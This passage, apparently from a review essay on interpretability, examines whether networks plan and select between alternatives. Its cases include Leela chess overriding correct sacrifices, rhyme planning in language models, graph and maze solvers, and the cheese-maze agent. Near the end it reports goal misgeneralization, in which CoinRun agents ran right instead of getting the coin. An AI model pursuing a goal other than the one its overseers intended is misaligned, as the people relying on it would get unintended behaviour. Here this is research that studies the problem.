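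| Cutting that link and the same link in a second head removes the correct move from first place | 44.4% | 7.5% when they cut each head's strongest other link |
| The probe finds the third move | Up to 79% accuracy | 90% on solved puzzles |

The second and third tests used 2,068 puzzles in which patching had shown look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first after the next-to-last layer. The resulting figures are lower bounds, since information about future moves can also travel by other paths. They show that look-ahead helped produce many of these solutions, but not how many came from a simpler preference for forceful moves.

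In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move was still ranked first after the last attention step, so the final feed-forward step replaced it. That step processes each square separately, so the change doesn't come from a last round of look-ahead between squares, although earlier layers may have supplied the information behind it.

In 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, the correct line involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network replaces the correct move with a quiet one. Nearly half of the correct lines end in checkmate, and about half of those end on the player's second move.

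### A value the policy does not follow

Sandmann and colleagues played the correct move and the move Leela's policy favored, then ran the network on each resulting position. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head gave the player a higher probability of winning after the correct move. A researcher who assumed that the policy picks the move with the highest estimated chance of winning would therefore have mispredicted Leela's move in almost all of these puzzles.

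The value head gives this estimate only after the move is on the board. In the original position, its average estimate for forgotten puzzles was much lower:

| Average probability of winning | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first move | 21.6% | 63.0% |
| After the correct first move | 75.6% | 88.6% |

So the two heads don't give conflicting outputs for the same position. The 97.0% figure shows that the network can evaluate the outcome when that outcome is its input, but not that it has computed a value for the correct line by the time it rejects that line.

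The 21.6% estimate is close to what one would expect if the policy chose the next move. Sandmann and colleagues took the estimated chance of winning after each legal move and weighted it by the policy's probability for that move. The average for forgotten puzzles was 23.0%. The correct move had an average probability of 16.9% and led to a 75.7% chance of winning, so it contributed 12.8 percentage points, more than half of that average. An estimate based on the player finding the best move should have been at least about 75%. The value head's output is therefore consistent with the policy's preferences, including its mistakes, and is not evidence of a separate score that the policy uses to choose moves.

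The external search plays out each candidate move, runs the value head on the resulting position and uses the estimate to help choose a move. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that Leela used in its training games, the correct move received the most visits in 99.4% of forgotten puzzles, and its average share of all visits was 93.1%. The engine therefore finds the right move with the same network and value head once a selection rule uses the values.

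The visits are also the policy head's training target. If these positions had occurred in training, the target would have favoured the correct move, so the mistake doesn't come from a target that prefers safer moves here. The next-to-last layer's policy was closer to the target than the final output was in 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, but in only 7.3% of solved ones, so the last layer usually helps. Sandmann and colleagues think the last layer applies a learned preference for safe play that works well in ordinary games but carries over to rare positions where it is wrong.

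The policy's top move is the final decision only when the engine runs without search. In the full engine, the policy mainly guides which moves the search explores, and a probability of 16% for a winning sacrifice is often enough for the search to find it. The engine found the correct move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles when limited to eight positions, and in 99.1% when limited to 2,048. When the search used the next-to-last layer's policy instead, the figures were 75.3% and 99.3%. The override makes the full engine slower to find these solutions but rarely prevents it from finding them.

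### Steering against safe play

To test whether a preference for safe play causes the override, Sandmann and colleagues first measured how much each layer favours different properties of a position. They took the properties from Stockfish 8, a 2016 version of the engine with a hand-written evaluation that has separate terms for things like king safety and threats. For a property c, they calculated

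Δc = Σ π(m) · Δc(m),

where π(m) is the layer's probability for move m and Δc(m) is how much the move changes the property. For example, if a layer gives 70% to a move that raises king safety by 20 points and 30% to one that lowers it by 40, its preference for king safety is 14 − 12 = 2. Over 10,000 positions from games between engines, the early and middle layers favoured threatening the opponent. The late layers increasingly favoured protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

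The researchers then calculated which direction in the activations would increase the full network's preference for each property, again using positions from ordinary games. Steering the network at layer 13 to put less emphasis on reducing the opponent's threats worked best, raising the share of puzzles solved in a general set of 10,000 from 88.6% to 92.4%. At the strength that worked best on the whole set, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. With the same setting, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles that weren't in the general set. Steering in random directions had a much smaller effect.

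Steering at an early layer gives more direct evidence that something late in the network overrides the solution. Steering at layer 2 had little effect on the correct move's probability in the middle layers. In the forgotten puzzles that steering recovered, about three quarters of the gain in log odds came in the final layer. Early steering therefore seems to weaken the override more than it helps the network find the solution.

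But the steering may also work by making aggressive moves more likely, whatever the look-ahead has found. The correct first move in 98.3% of forgotten puzzles is a capture, check or sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues tested this explanation across 31 properties and found that steering with those more closely tied to such moves tended to recover more forgotten puzzles, with a correlation of 0.45. Three of the four safety-related properties worked better than this correlation predicted, so the preference for aggressive moves doesn't explain the whole effect. The best setting also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before. Those puzzles had no earlier first-place solution to restore, so at least part of the improvement probably comes from making aggressive moves more likely in general.

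These results also don't show whether the preference for safe play is a selecting objective. Leela might estimate how safe the position will be after each move and favour the safest. That would be a score over outcomes, though only one move ahead. It might instead have learned to favour quiet moves without estimating what follows. The steering added the same direction to all 64 squares, so it could change the network's overall preference without identifying a separate score for each move. Researchers could compare quiet moves that differ in how safe they leave the player and see whether the last layer favours the safer ones.

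Sandmann and colleagues list as a limitation that they don't know how the network implements the preference. They found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks but ran their causal tests on only one. Stockfish's terms are proxies for whatever Leela represents, and they cover only the position after a single move. The override could depend on something particular to chess or on how Leela rescales its activations, which differs from how most modern language models do it. Sandmann and colleagues still expect similar overrides in networks that run without an external search, because any network trained on many kinds of input learns tendencies that are right on average. They point out that without a search, nothing would correct the mistake before it reached the output.

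## Candidate words and unchosen branches in language models

Leela's engine can recover when its network initially favors a poor move, because a program outside the network tries the alternatives. A language model normally writes without such a program. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, outputs one token, and repeats this with the token added to the text. If the model represents several plans for what it will write, the rule that chooses between them must be somewhere in this computation, apart from any randomness in how each token is drawn.

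Most of the evidence comes from rhyming couplets. The first line restricts how the second can end but usually leaves several suitable words. A model could write the second line without regard to its ending and find a rhyme when it gets there, or it could choose an ending first and write towards it.

### Two rhymes before the line begins

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected the model to improvise, with "rabbit" becoming likely only when it reached the end of the line, because the word fit both the sound and the meaning.

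To see where the word "rabbit" came from, the researchers built an attribution graph, a map of which features contributed to which others on this one prompt. They trained a transcoder with 30 million features to reproduce the output of the model's feed-forward steps, then replaced those steps with the features. They added error terms for whatever the features missed and kept the original model's attention patterns. They then traced backwards from the output "rabbit" through the features that had contributed to it, dropped the weak contributions, and grouped related features by hand. Because the graph describes a substitute for the model, they treated it as a set of hypotheses to test on the model itself.

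In the graph, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline token that ends the first line, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features contributed to the final word. They also contributed to the word "like" by activating features that usually come before comparisons.

Lindsey and colleagues then edited the features at the newline and let the model write the line again. When they suppressed "rabbit", it wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The middle of the line changed as well as the ending, so the planned word had influenced the words leading up to it. In another test, they suppressed both candidates and injected a "green" feature from a different poem, trying this edit at one token at a time. Only the edit at the newline changed the final word.

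They also injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night", but injecting "green" changed the line to "Upon the meadow's verdant green". One of the successes they show for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", so the feature may represent the animal as well as the word.

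The injections show that the model can write towards a word that researchers supply, but not that the word was already a candidate. Suppressing "rabbit" gives better evidence of an existing candidate, because "habit" was active before the edit and the model then used it. The same kind of test would show whether the Sokoban network can carry out its losing route. The "rabbit" result still leaves some doubt, because few words rhyme with "grab it" and the model could have found "habit" while writing the line. If the "habit" features at the newline led the model to use the word, suppressing both candidates there should make "habit" less likely than suppressing "rabbit" alone.

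Lindsey and colleagues don't explain why the model chose "rabbit" over "habit". Both words fit the rhyme, but only "rabbit" also fits the carrot, so its features may simply have received more activation. In that case, the model would be adding up associations without evaluating the finished line. They write that models "use these goal representations internally to select for goal-maximizing behavior". Their evidence is that the model chose intermediate words to suit "rabbit", which doesn't show that it chose "rabbit" by comparing the lines each candidate would produce.

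It is also uncertain how often the model plans. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. They say the transcoder may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan. Their graphs gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are successes. Because the graphs keep attention patterns fixed, they also can't explain why one position attends to another. This is a serious gap for rhyme, because later studies found that attention heads carry the rhyme from the first line to the second.

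### Looking for the plan in open models

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat these experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, because the model and its transcoder are private. Other researchers have looked for the same behaviour in models with public weights.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. It answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They count a feature as planning for a later word if it meets two conditions:

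- The later word is among those the feature most strongly promotes when they apply the logit lens to it.
- Subtracting the feature changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and removes the later word from the output.

The study found nothing that met both conditions at any point in the line. Features that promoted "habit" affected the output only at the final token. The model seemed to combine cues from the sound of the first line and from phrases that express compulsion, such as "had to grab".

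The second condition can miss the start of a plan. Haiku's "rabbit" and "habit" lines share their first three words, so Haiku's plan would not count until the model was about to write "like". But Nainani and colleagues checked every word of Gemma's line, so this condition alone would not have made them miss a similar plan.

The same model met both conditions on some programming tasks. One task was to compute the nth tetrahedral number, the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with n layers. The model wrote the formula n(n+1)(n+2)/6, and the researchers traced the plan for the later "2" back to a first-layer feature on the word "find" in the instructions. When they suppressed this plan, the model started a recursive solution that failed the tests. This might be a switch between two candidate algorithms, but the experiment doesn't show whether the model represented the recursive one before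 the edit, or what had favoured the formula. The first layer is also an odd place for a plan about a formula, so the edit may have disturbed the model in some other way.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) divides planning into two parts. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word causes the model to output that word at least two tokens later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write words that prepare for the planned word. For example, a model completing "The capital of Texas" may represent "Austin" before it writes "is". This is forward planning if the representation later causes the model to output "Austin", but it is not backward planning, because the model could have predicted "is" without knowing the answer.

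One study tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an", because the intended noun is "accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a", while the 14-billion model chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it. Features for the planned noun were active before the article. Removing these features made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it much more likely in cases where the model had failed. The same edits had little effect when the correct article was "a", so planning seems to matter mostly when the model needs the less common article. Each sentence has only one intended answer, so the task doesn't involve choosing between candidates.

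On 985 couplets, the largest of these models produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. Near the end of the second line, features that mark the approaching line ending made the model attend back to the end of the first line and copy its rhyme sound. Replacing the features for that sound with those from another couplet made the larger models switch to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. However, the words they wrote in the middle of the line under the edit did not make the new rhyme more likely. While the edit was active, the model was as likely to reach that rhyme from its original line as from the line it had written under the edit.

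Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the language models they studied plan forwards but show little backward planning over a whole line. In a few couplets, the largest model had active features for a specific word shortly before writing it, such as a feature for "night" before "in the night". The rhyme sound limits which words the model can use, but they don't identify what selects one of those words over another.

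In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion from 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They collected lines ending in words from ten rhyme families, such as "-ing" and "-ight". To steer a model from one family to another, they took the average difference between the activations for lines in the two families, multiplied it by 1.5, and added it at a single token near the end of the first line. Without steering, Gemma 2 9B followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

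To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second line, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. If the remaining words prepare for a rhyme, the model should produce that rhyme more often than chance, and every model did. When given lines written under steering toward a new rhyme, the models produced that rhyme about as often as they produced the original rhyme when given unsteered lines.

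The two groups' tests contradict each other less than their conclusions do. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place, so the model could use it to find a rhyme whatever the second line contained. Maar and colleagues removed that line, which makes their test better at detecting a weak influence from the second line's wording. But their test doesn't show how early the plan formed. The words "bathed in a golden" make "light" a natural next word even if the model didn't plan an ending until it wrote "bathed".

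Maar and colleagues also found two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B that read from the end of the first line. In four examples, copying only these heads' activations from a steered run restored 59% to 93% of steering's effect. Feed-forward steps in later layers then turn the rhyme into a particular word. If "light" and "night" compete in this model, those later layers are a good place to look, but Maar and colleagues don't explain what would decide between the two words.

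### Whether the newline holds a plan

Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all 23 models, but the steering may only change the model's record of the sound it has to match. The newline after that word is a better place to look for a plan because it has no sound of its own. If editing the newline changes the rhyme, the model must have moved information there and used it later. Maar and colleagues found a strong effect at the newline only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

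Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the information present at the newline with the information the model uses. They trained linear probes to predict the rhyming word a model would later write. These probes did much better at the newline than at the tokens after it in the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models they tested. In Gemma 3, the gap between the newline and the first token of the second line grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. On ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess based on word frequencies.

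They then patched in the newline's activations from a run on a line with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, up to 63% of the completions followed the other rhyme, but this estimate comes from only five pairs of prompts, and the rate varied a lot between them. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, patching the newline had almost no effect, while patching the last word of the first line worked at every layer. The rhyme was readable at the newline in these two models, but they did not rely on it there. The Sokoban probes may likewise have read information that the network did not use.

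In Gemma 3 27B, a small group of attention heads carries the rhyme to the newline. Patching the three heads that attended most strongly to the last word had almost no effect, but patching five together changed the rhyme in 46% of completions. A stricter version that isolated the route from the last word through those heads changed it in 57%, which was 90% of the effect of replacing everything at the newline. These results explain how the model carries a constraint from one token to another. But the patched runs differed in their rhyme sounds, so the experiment didn't compare two candidate words that both satisfied the constraint, and Ma and Rui don't identify a rule for choosing one.

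Two papers by the same author show that the effect of an edit at the wrong position can easily look like evidence of a plan. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) first reported in April that Gemma 2 2B commits to a rhyme early and that no later layer corrects the commitment. In one poem, suppressing features for words like "about" and injecting "around" raised the probability of "around" to 46%, but only at one position.

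Jacopin revised the paper in July to clarify that this position was the last token of the prompt, immediately before the missing rhyme word. Editing the newline had no effect. An edit just before the output can change the next word without any advance plan, so the result is weak evidence of early commitment. Jacopin also suggests that models with up to 16 layers search for rhymes without committing to one, while deeper models commit. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, the logit lens shows rhyming words appearing in layers 11 to 14 and then disappearing, much as solutions do in Leela. This comparison covers only two models, and Jacopin calls the threshold a hypothesis in the revised paper. Jacopin identifies attention heads that carry the chosen rhyme, but does not identify a score or other mechanism that compares the alternatives.

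In September, *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) extended the tests to four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and six sets of transcoder features. In all 247 cases where an injected feature had a detectable effect, the effect was greatest at the final token of the prompt. Random directions had much less influence, but most of it was also at that token. The location of the peak therefore shows where an edit can most easily affect the next word. This doesn't explain the result for Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the effective newline was several words before the rhyme.

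Jacopin next ended the prompts at the newline, so the models had to write the whole final line. In Gemma 2 2B, the injected "around" became the first word in 703 of 720 lines, but it did not change the rhyme. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymed with "about". Slightly more lines seemed to end with the new rhyme, but the increase disappeared when Jacopin excluded lines that repeated the injected word.

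A final test did not use features. Jacopin wrote pairs of poems that were identical up to the newline except for the word that set the rhyme, then replaced the newline's activations at every layer of Gemma 2 2B with those from the other poem. The model used the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. The experiment was large enough to detect a rate of about 1.4%. Jacopin calls improvisation the simplest explanation for these models, but also "an inference from absence", because the experiments did not find a plan but did not rule one out either.

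### Model size and features that the tools may miss

The results at the newline don't line up neatly with the number of parameters.

| Model | Parameters | Effect of newline edits on the rhyme | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four small Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 models | 0.6–2.6 billion | None found | Jacopin |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9 billion | Strong | Maar and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | Strong | Maar and colleagues; Ma and Rui |
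| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | Close to none | Ma and Rui |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | Close to none | Ma and Rui |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Not public | Strong | Lindsey and colleagues |

Size probably explains part of the difference. Larger Qwen3 models plan better for "a" and "an", and information about the rhyme at the newline becomes easier to read as models grow. The Gemma models with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters use the newline, but the 2-billion-parameter one doesn't. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because a 70-billion-parameter Llama model doesn't use it either. Architecture or training must also matter, and these studies don't show which.

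Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning develops late because it is hard to learn. A model has to represent the planned word and learn how to prepare for it in each kind of context. Ordinary training also does less to encourage this, because the model predicts each next token of an existing text. If it wrongly predicts "a", the training text still supplies "an" for the following prediction. A model trained on text it wrote would have to continue from its own mistakes.

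Some of the negative results may have occurred because the tools missed relevant features. Lindsey and colleagues had 30 million features and traced them backwards from a particular output. Jacopin's transcoders were much smaller, and he selected features by the words they directly promote, which favours features that act just before the output. Nainani and colleagues also required a plan to point towards a recognisable word. A model might represent its ending more abstractly, and neither method would find that.

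Patching, which doesn't depend on finding features, also showed no effect at the newline in Gemma 2 2B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, so missed features probably don't explain the negative result there. These models could still have a plan somewhere else, particularly at the last word of the first line, where it would be hard to separate from the sound of the word.

These patching experiments also tested only whether the rhyme changed, not whether the model chose between words that rhyme with each other. A model might hold "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline and use that information to choose between them, even if it takes the rhyme sound from the previous word. To look for this, researchers could patch between poems with the same rhyme but different preferred endings and record which word the model chooses. As a control, Jacopin patched between poems whose third lines rhymed with each other,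 but counted only how many of the new lines still rhymed.

Among the rhyme studies, only the one on Claude 3.5 Haiku shows two specific words active together before the line begins. The others show how a model stores or carries the rhyme that any candidate word would have to satisfy. Without two identified candidates, researchers can't test why the model chooses one over the other.

### Information about an unchosen path

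Graphs make alternatives easier to specify than poems do, because researchers can build a problem with exactly two correct answers. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small transformers to find paths through graphs. Each prompt listed a graph's edges in random order, and the model had to output the nodes along a path from start to goal. Short paths had four nodes and long ones six, including both ends. Every graph had two correct paths and a decoy that shared no nodes with either.

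The researchers wanted to know whether the model's activations on the prompt contained information about the correct path it would not take. They trained one network to compress all the activations from the prompt, except those in the last layer, into a single code from a limited set. Another network compressed whole paths into codes. They then measured the mutual information between the codes, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

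I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) · log [p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b))].

The sum runs over every pair of codes a and b, and p is how often a code or pair occurs. Suppose each code has two equally common values. If the two codes always match, each gives one bit of information about the other. This falls to about 0.19 bits if they match three quarters of the time, and to zero if they are unrelated.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues took only the problems that the model had solved and divided the information in its activations about the unchosen correct path by the information about the decoy. They compared ordinary training, in which the model predicts the next token, with training in which it predicts several tokens at once.

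| Training | Ratio, short paths | Accuracy, short paths | Ratio, long paths | Accuracy, long paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Several tokens | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

All four ratios are above 1, so the models retain some information that distinguishes an unused solution from a decoy. The ratio is much lower for long paths. Predicting several tokens was associated with a higher ratio and better accuracy on long paths, but slightly lower values of both on short ones. Richer information about alternatives may help a model solve the problem, or a model that has learned the task better may represent the whole graph better.

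The model could have this information without treating the second path as a candidate. For example, it might work backwards from the goal and mark every node that leads there, including nodes on both correct paths. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found some sign of working backwards, since activations from short-path prompts carried more information about the second intermediate node than about the first. Marking useful nodes is part of finding a path, but it doesn't require the model to assemble two complete paths and compare them.

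Mutual information is also an average over many graphs, so the ratios can't show that both paths were present in any particular case. The ratios depend on the compressed codes as well as on the model. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use them for comparisons, not as a direct measure of planning, and they report no intervention on the unchosen path. A causal test would be to disrupt the representation of the chosen path without changing the prompt and see whether the model outputs the other path. Disrupting only the representation of the unchosen path would show whether it normally affects the decision.

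The experiment doesn't address why the model chooses one correct path over the other. Both paths have the same length and reach the same goal, so a preference could come from the order of the edges in the prompt or from a slight bias towards certain node names. Researchers could reorder the edges or swap the names to see whether the choice changes.

### Several branches in one continuous thought

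A model that reasons in words has to output one token before it computes the next, so each step tends to commit it to one line of reasoning. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) removed this restriction with a method called Coconut, described in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. Their model feeds the last layer's activations back in as its next input instead of turning them into a token. After several such steps, called continuous thoughts, it returns to ordinary text.

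On a graph-like reasoning task, Hao and colleagues examined what a continuous thought contained by making the model return to text early and reading the probabilities it gave to possible next steps. Several steps could have substantial probability at once. The researchers interpreted this as a parallel search, and the probabilities as an implicit value function that estimates how likely each step is to lead to the answer. But uncertainty about a single next step would also spread probability over several options, as when a logit lens shows several likely words. Stronger evidence would come from changing one branch's contribution to the thought and checking whether the model's later reasoning changes only for that branch.

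In *Reasoning by Superposition*, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) proved that such a model could hold many branches. In their construction, a two-layer transformer has to decide which of two destinations is reachable from a starting node in a graph. Each continuous thought combines the vectors for all the nodes reached so far, and each step adds their neighbours. The model needs at most as many steps as the graph's diameter, which is the greatest distance between any two connected nodes.

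In this construction, the selection rule is known because the researchers designed it. The model picks the destination whose vector is present in the final combination. It follows many branches at once without scoring any complete route. A longer route has no disadvantage as long as the model takes enough steps to reach its end.

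## Agents that solve mazes or choose between several targets

Zhu and colleagues designed that selection rule by hand, but ordinary training can also produce a network that finds routes without scoring them. For example, the maze network that Garriga-Alonso's team studied before Sokoban fills in dead ends until only the route to the goal is left.

### Filling dead ends

Suppose the start S leads to a junction A. From A, one corridor runs through B to the goal G, and another runs through C to a dead end at D. D has walls on three sides, so the network treats it as a wall after the first round. C then has walls on three sides and becomes a wall in the second round. A still has two open neighbours, S and B, so the filling stops, leaving S, A, B and G. The start and the goal have to be exempt, or the procedure would erase the route from both ends.

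The route is what remains after the dead ends are filled. If the goal moves to D, the same procedure fills the other corridor. But the procedure can only connect two points, so *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* concludes that the network is of little use for studying more capable mesa-optimizers.

*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) tested DT-Net, a published network of the same design. DT-Net's output matched that of dead-end filling on 98.8% of 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops. The network was trained only on 9 × 9 mazes without loops, but with enough iterations it solved every loop-free test maze up to 99 × 99.

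Mazes with loops are the most informative here. If a second corridor connects A to the goal, no square on either route is a dead end, so dead-end filling keeps both routes. DT-Net also keeps both, even when run for longer, and has no rule for choosing between them.

The match with dead-end filling is only approximate. In every training maze, the start had a single open neighbour. When Knutson and colleagues allowed more than one, accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, although dead-end filling would have solved these mazes too. They also retrained networks with some loops in the training mazes, and even a tiny share of mazes with loops greatly improved performance on them. They suspect that these networks learned a different algorithm, but they couldn't identify it. A network that returns one route through a maze with loops must have some way of choosing it, so the retrained networks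 would be better places to look for a selection rule.

### Working back from the goal

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) explains how a small transformer finds paths in trees. Each prompt lists the edges of a 16-node tree, followed by a goal and the root. The model must output the nodes on the path from the root to the goal. It has six layers with one attention head each and solved 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

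Take a smaller tree in which node 1 leads to 2 and 3, node 2 leads to 4 and 5, and node 3 leads to 6 and 7. The root is 1 and the goal is 6. The model works out the first step as follows:

1. In the first layer, it copies each edge's parent to the position of its child, so the position for 6 also holds 3. It also copies the goal to the last position in the prompt.
2. In the second layer, the attention head looks for the edge that ends at 6 and copies its parent, 3, to the last position.
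3. In the third layer, the head does the same for 3 and finds 1, which is where the path starts. The next node must therefore be 3.

*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025), a theoretical paper on the same problem, explains why working backwards is easier. A node can have several children but only one parent, so only going down the tree requires a choice. Backward chaining, as Brinkmann and colleagues call the procedure, therefore doesn't need a value to choose between branches.

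To test this account, the researchers replaced a head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at that height above the goal. If the head passes on only the identity of that node, the replacement should not reduce performance. The model kept close to 100% of its performance on paths of up to five edges, the longest that five layers can climb.

For longer paths, the model also chains backwards from other nodes and stores these pieces of the path at positions in the prompt that it doesn't otherwise need. It then joins pieces that overlap. For example, it can join a path from A to B, stored at one position, to a path from B to the goal, stored at the last position. The model therefore holds several partial plans at once, but they are parts of one route rather than alternative routes.

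When neither method reaches far enough, the model uses a heuristic. Heads in the last two layers raise the probability of child nodes that have children of their own, because a leaf that isn't the goal is a dead end. This is a rudimentary evaluation of where a step leads, and it fits Garriga-Alonso's broad signature of picking the best number out of many, although the number depends only on whether a node has children, not on whether it leads to the goal.

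Brinkmann and colleagues analysed only prompts that listed the edges from the leaves up to the root, and they don't claim that large language models solve the task this way. A more important limit is that every tree has exactly one path from root to goal. Neither their model nor DT-Net had to choose between valid plans in training, so we can't infer from their lack of a score what a network would learn if it had to. Both could still be useful for checking the tools, because a detector that reports scores for whole plans in either network is probably wrong.

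### A goal that training leaves open

An agent can also appear to pursue a goal without representing a plan. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

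When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles. They call this goal misgeneralization, where an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but acts as if pursuing a different reward.

Behaviour in training could not have shown whether the agent was going for the coin or just going right, as with the red doors in the example from "Risks from Learned Optimization". Either way, the agent would take the same path and earn the same 10 points, so which behaviour it learned depended on which was easier to learn.

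Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents also learned to find the coin anywhere in a level when training spread it over the rightmost 20% of the level. In a follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent learned to go for the coin by continuing to train on the new levels without any reward information from them.

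Besides "get the coin" and "go right", the agent's objective might have been to reach the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and walked through it every time, which supports "go right".

Their formal definition of goal misgeneralization also depends only on behaviour. For a sequence of moves τ, it compares two probabilities:

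p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R) and p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d).

The first sum runs over possible rewards R and the second over fixed policies d, and η is the prior probability of each. An agent misgeneralizes if it earns little reward but the pursuit of some reward explains its moves better than a fixed policy does. In a small grid world, a policy that walked to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of being an agent by this measure, compared with about 7% for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck.

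DT-Net would presumably also count as an agent on loop-free mazes, because it reliably finds the path to any goal it is given. The CoinRun agent could do well just by moving right and jumping over obstacles, so Langosco and colleagues say that their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimization. It shows that a trained agent can act on the wrong goal, but not that the agent stores the goal or uses it to compare plans.

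### The cheese and the corner

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies the internals of one of these agents. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 region at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes goes to the top-right corner.

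These mazes have no loops, so there is one direct path to the cheese and one to the corner. Mini and colleagues call the place where the two separate the decision square. Across 5,239 mazes with such a square, the agent reached the cheese about 71.4% of the time, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A logistic regression was right 82.4% of the time using three facts about each maze:

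- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

The third fact is interesting because an agent maximising its reward would respond to the number of steps to the cheese, not the straight-line distance through walls. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it. But leaving out the straight-line distance lowers the accuracy only to 81.7%, and its effect was zero or reversed in several of the other networks they checked, so the evidence that this distance matters is weak.

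They take the overall result as evidence that the network pursues several goals depending on context, as the theory of many learned drives would predict. The network's choice clearly depends on the maze, but it would also be predictable if the network used a single score that added nearness to the cheese and nearness to the corner. The regression therefore can't distinguish two goals from one score with two terms.

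A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid. The researchers looked at the activations and found 11 channels that are active where the cheese is. They tested these channels in 200 mazes by replacing their activations with those from another maze. The most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze. It still changed in 11% when the cheese was in the same place, so the channels also carry some other information.

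Writing to the channels moves the target. Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a large positive value often made the agent ignore the cheese and go to the corresponding part of the maze. To measure this over many squares, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves on the direct path to the target:

P = (π₁ · π₂ · … · π_t)^(1/t).

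On 13 × 13 mazes, P averaged 0.647 when the researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. P is a probability per step, so these averages make the control look stronger than it is. If every move had these probabilities, the agent would follow a ten-step path without deviating about 1.3% and 2.6% of the time, respectively. It could still arrive after a detour, which P doesn't count. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers didn't find. Targets far from the path to the top-right corner were harder to reach, which suggests that the agent still tends to head for that corner under the edit.

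The edits change where the network registers cheese, which is different from changing how much cheese counts in its choice. A further experiment makes this distinction clearer. The researchers took the difference between the activations with and without cheese and subtracted it while the agent was in the maze. The agent became much less likely to go for the cheese, but in most of the examples they examined, it behaved just as it would if the cheese were hidden. Adding the same difference had no effect on how often it went for the cheese. If the difference represented a score for the cheese, adding it should usually have made the agent go for the cheese more often, unless the score was already at its maximum.

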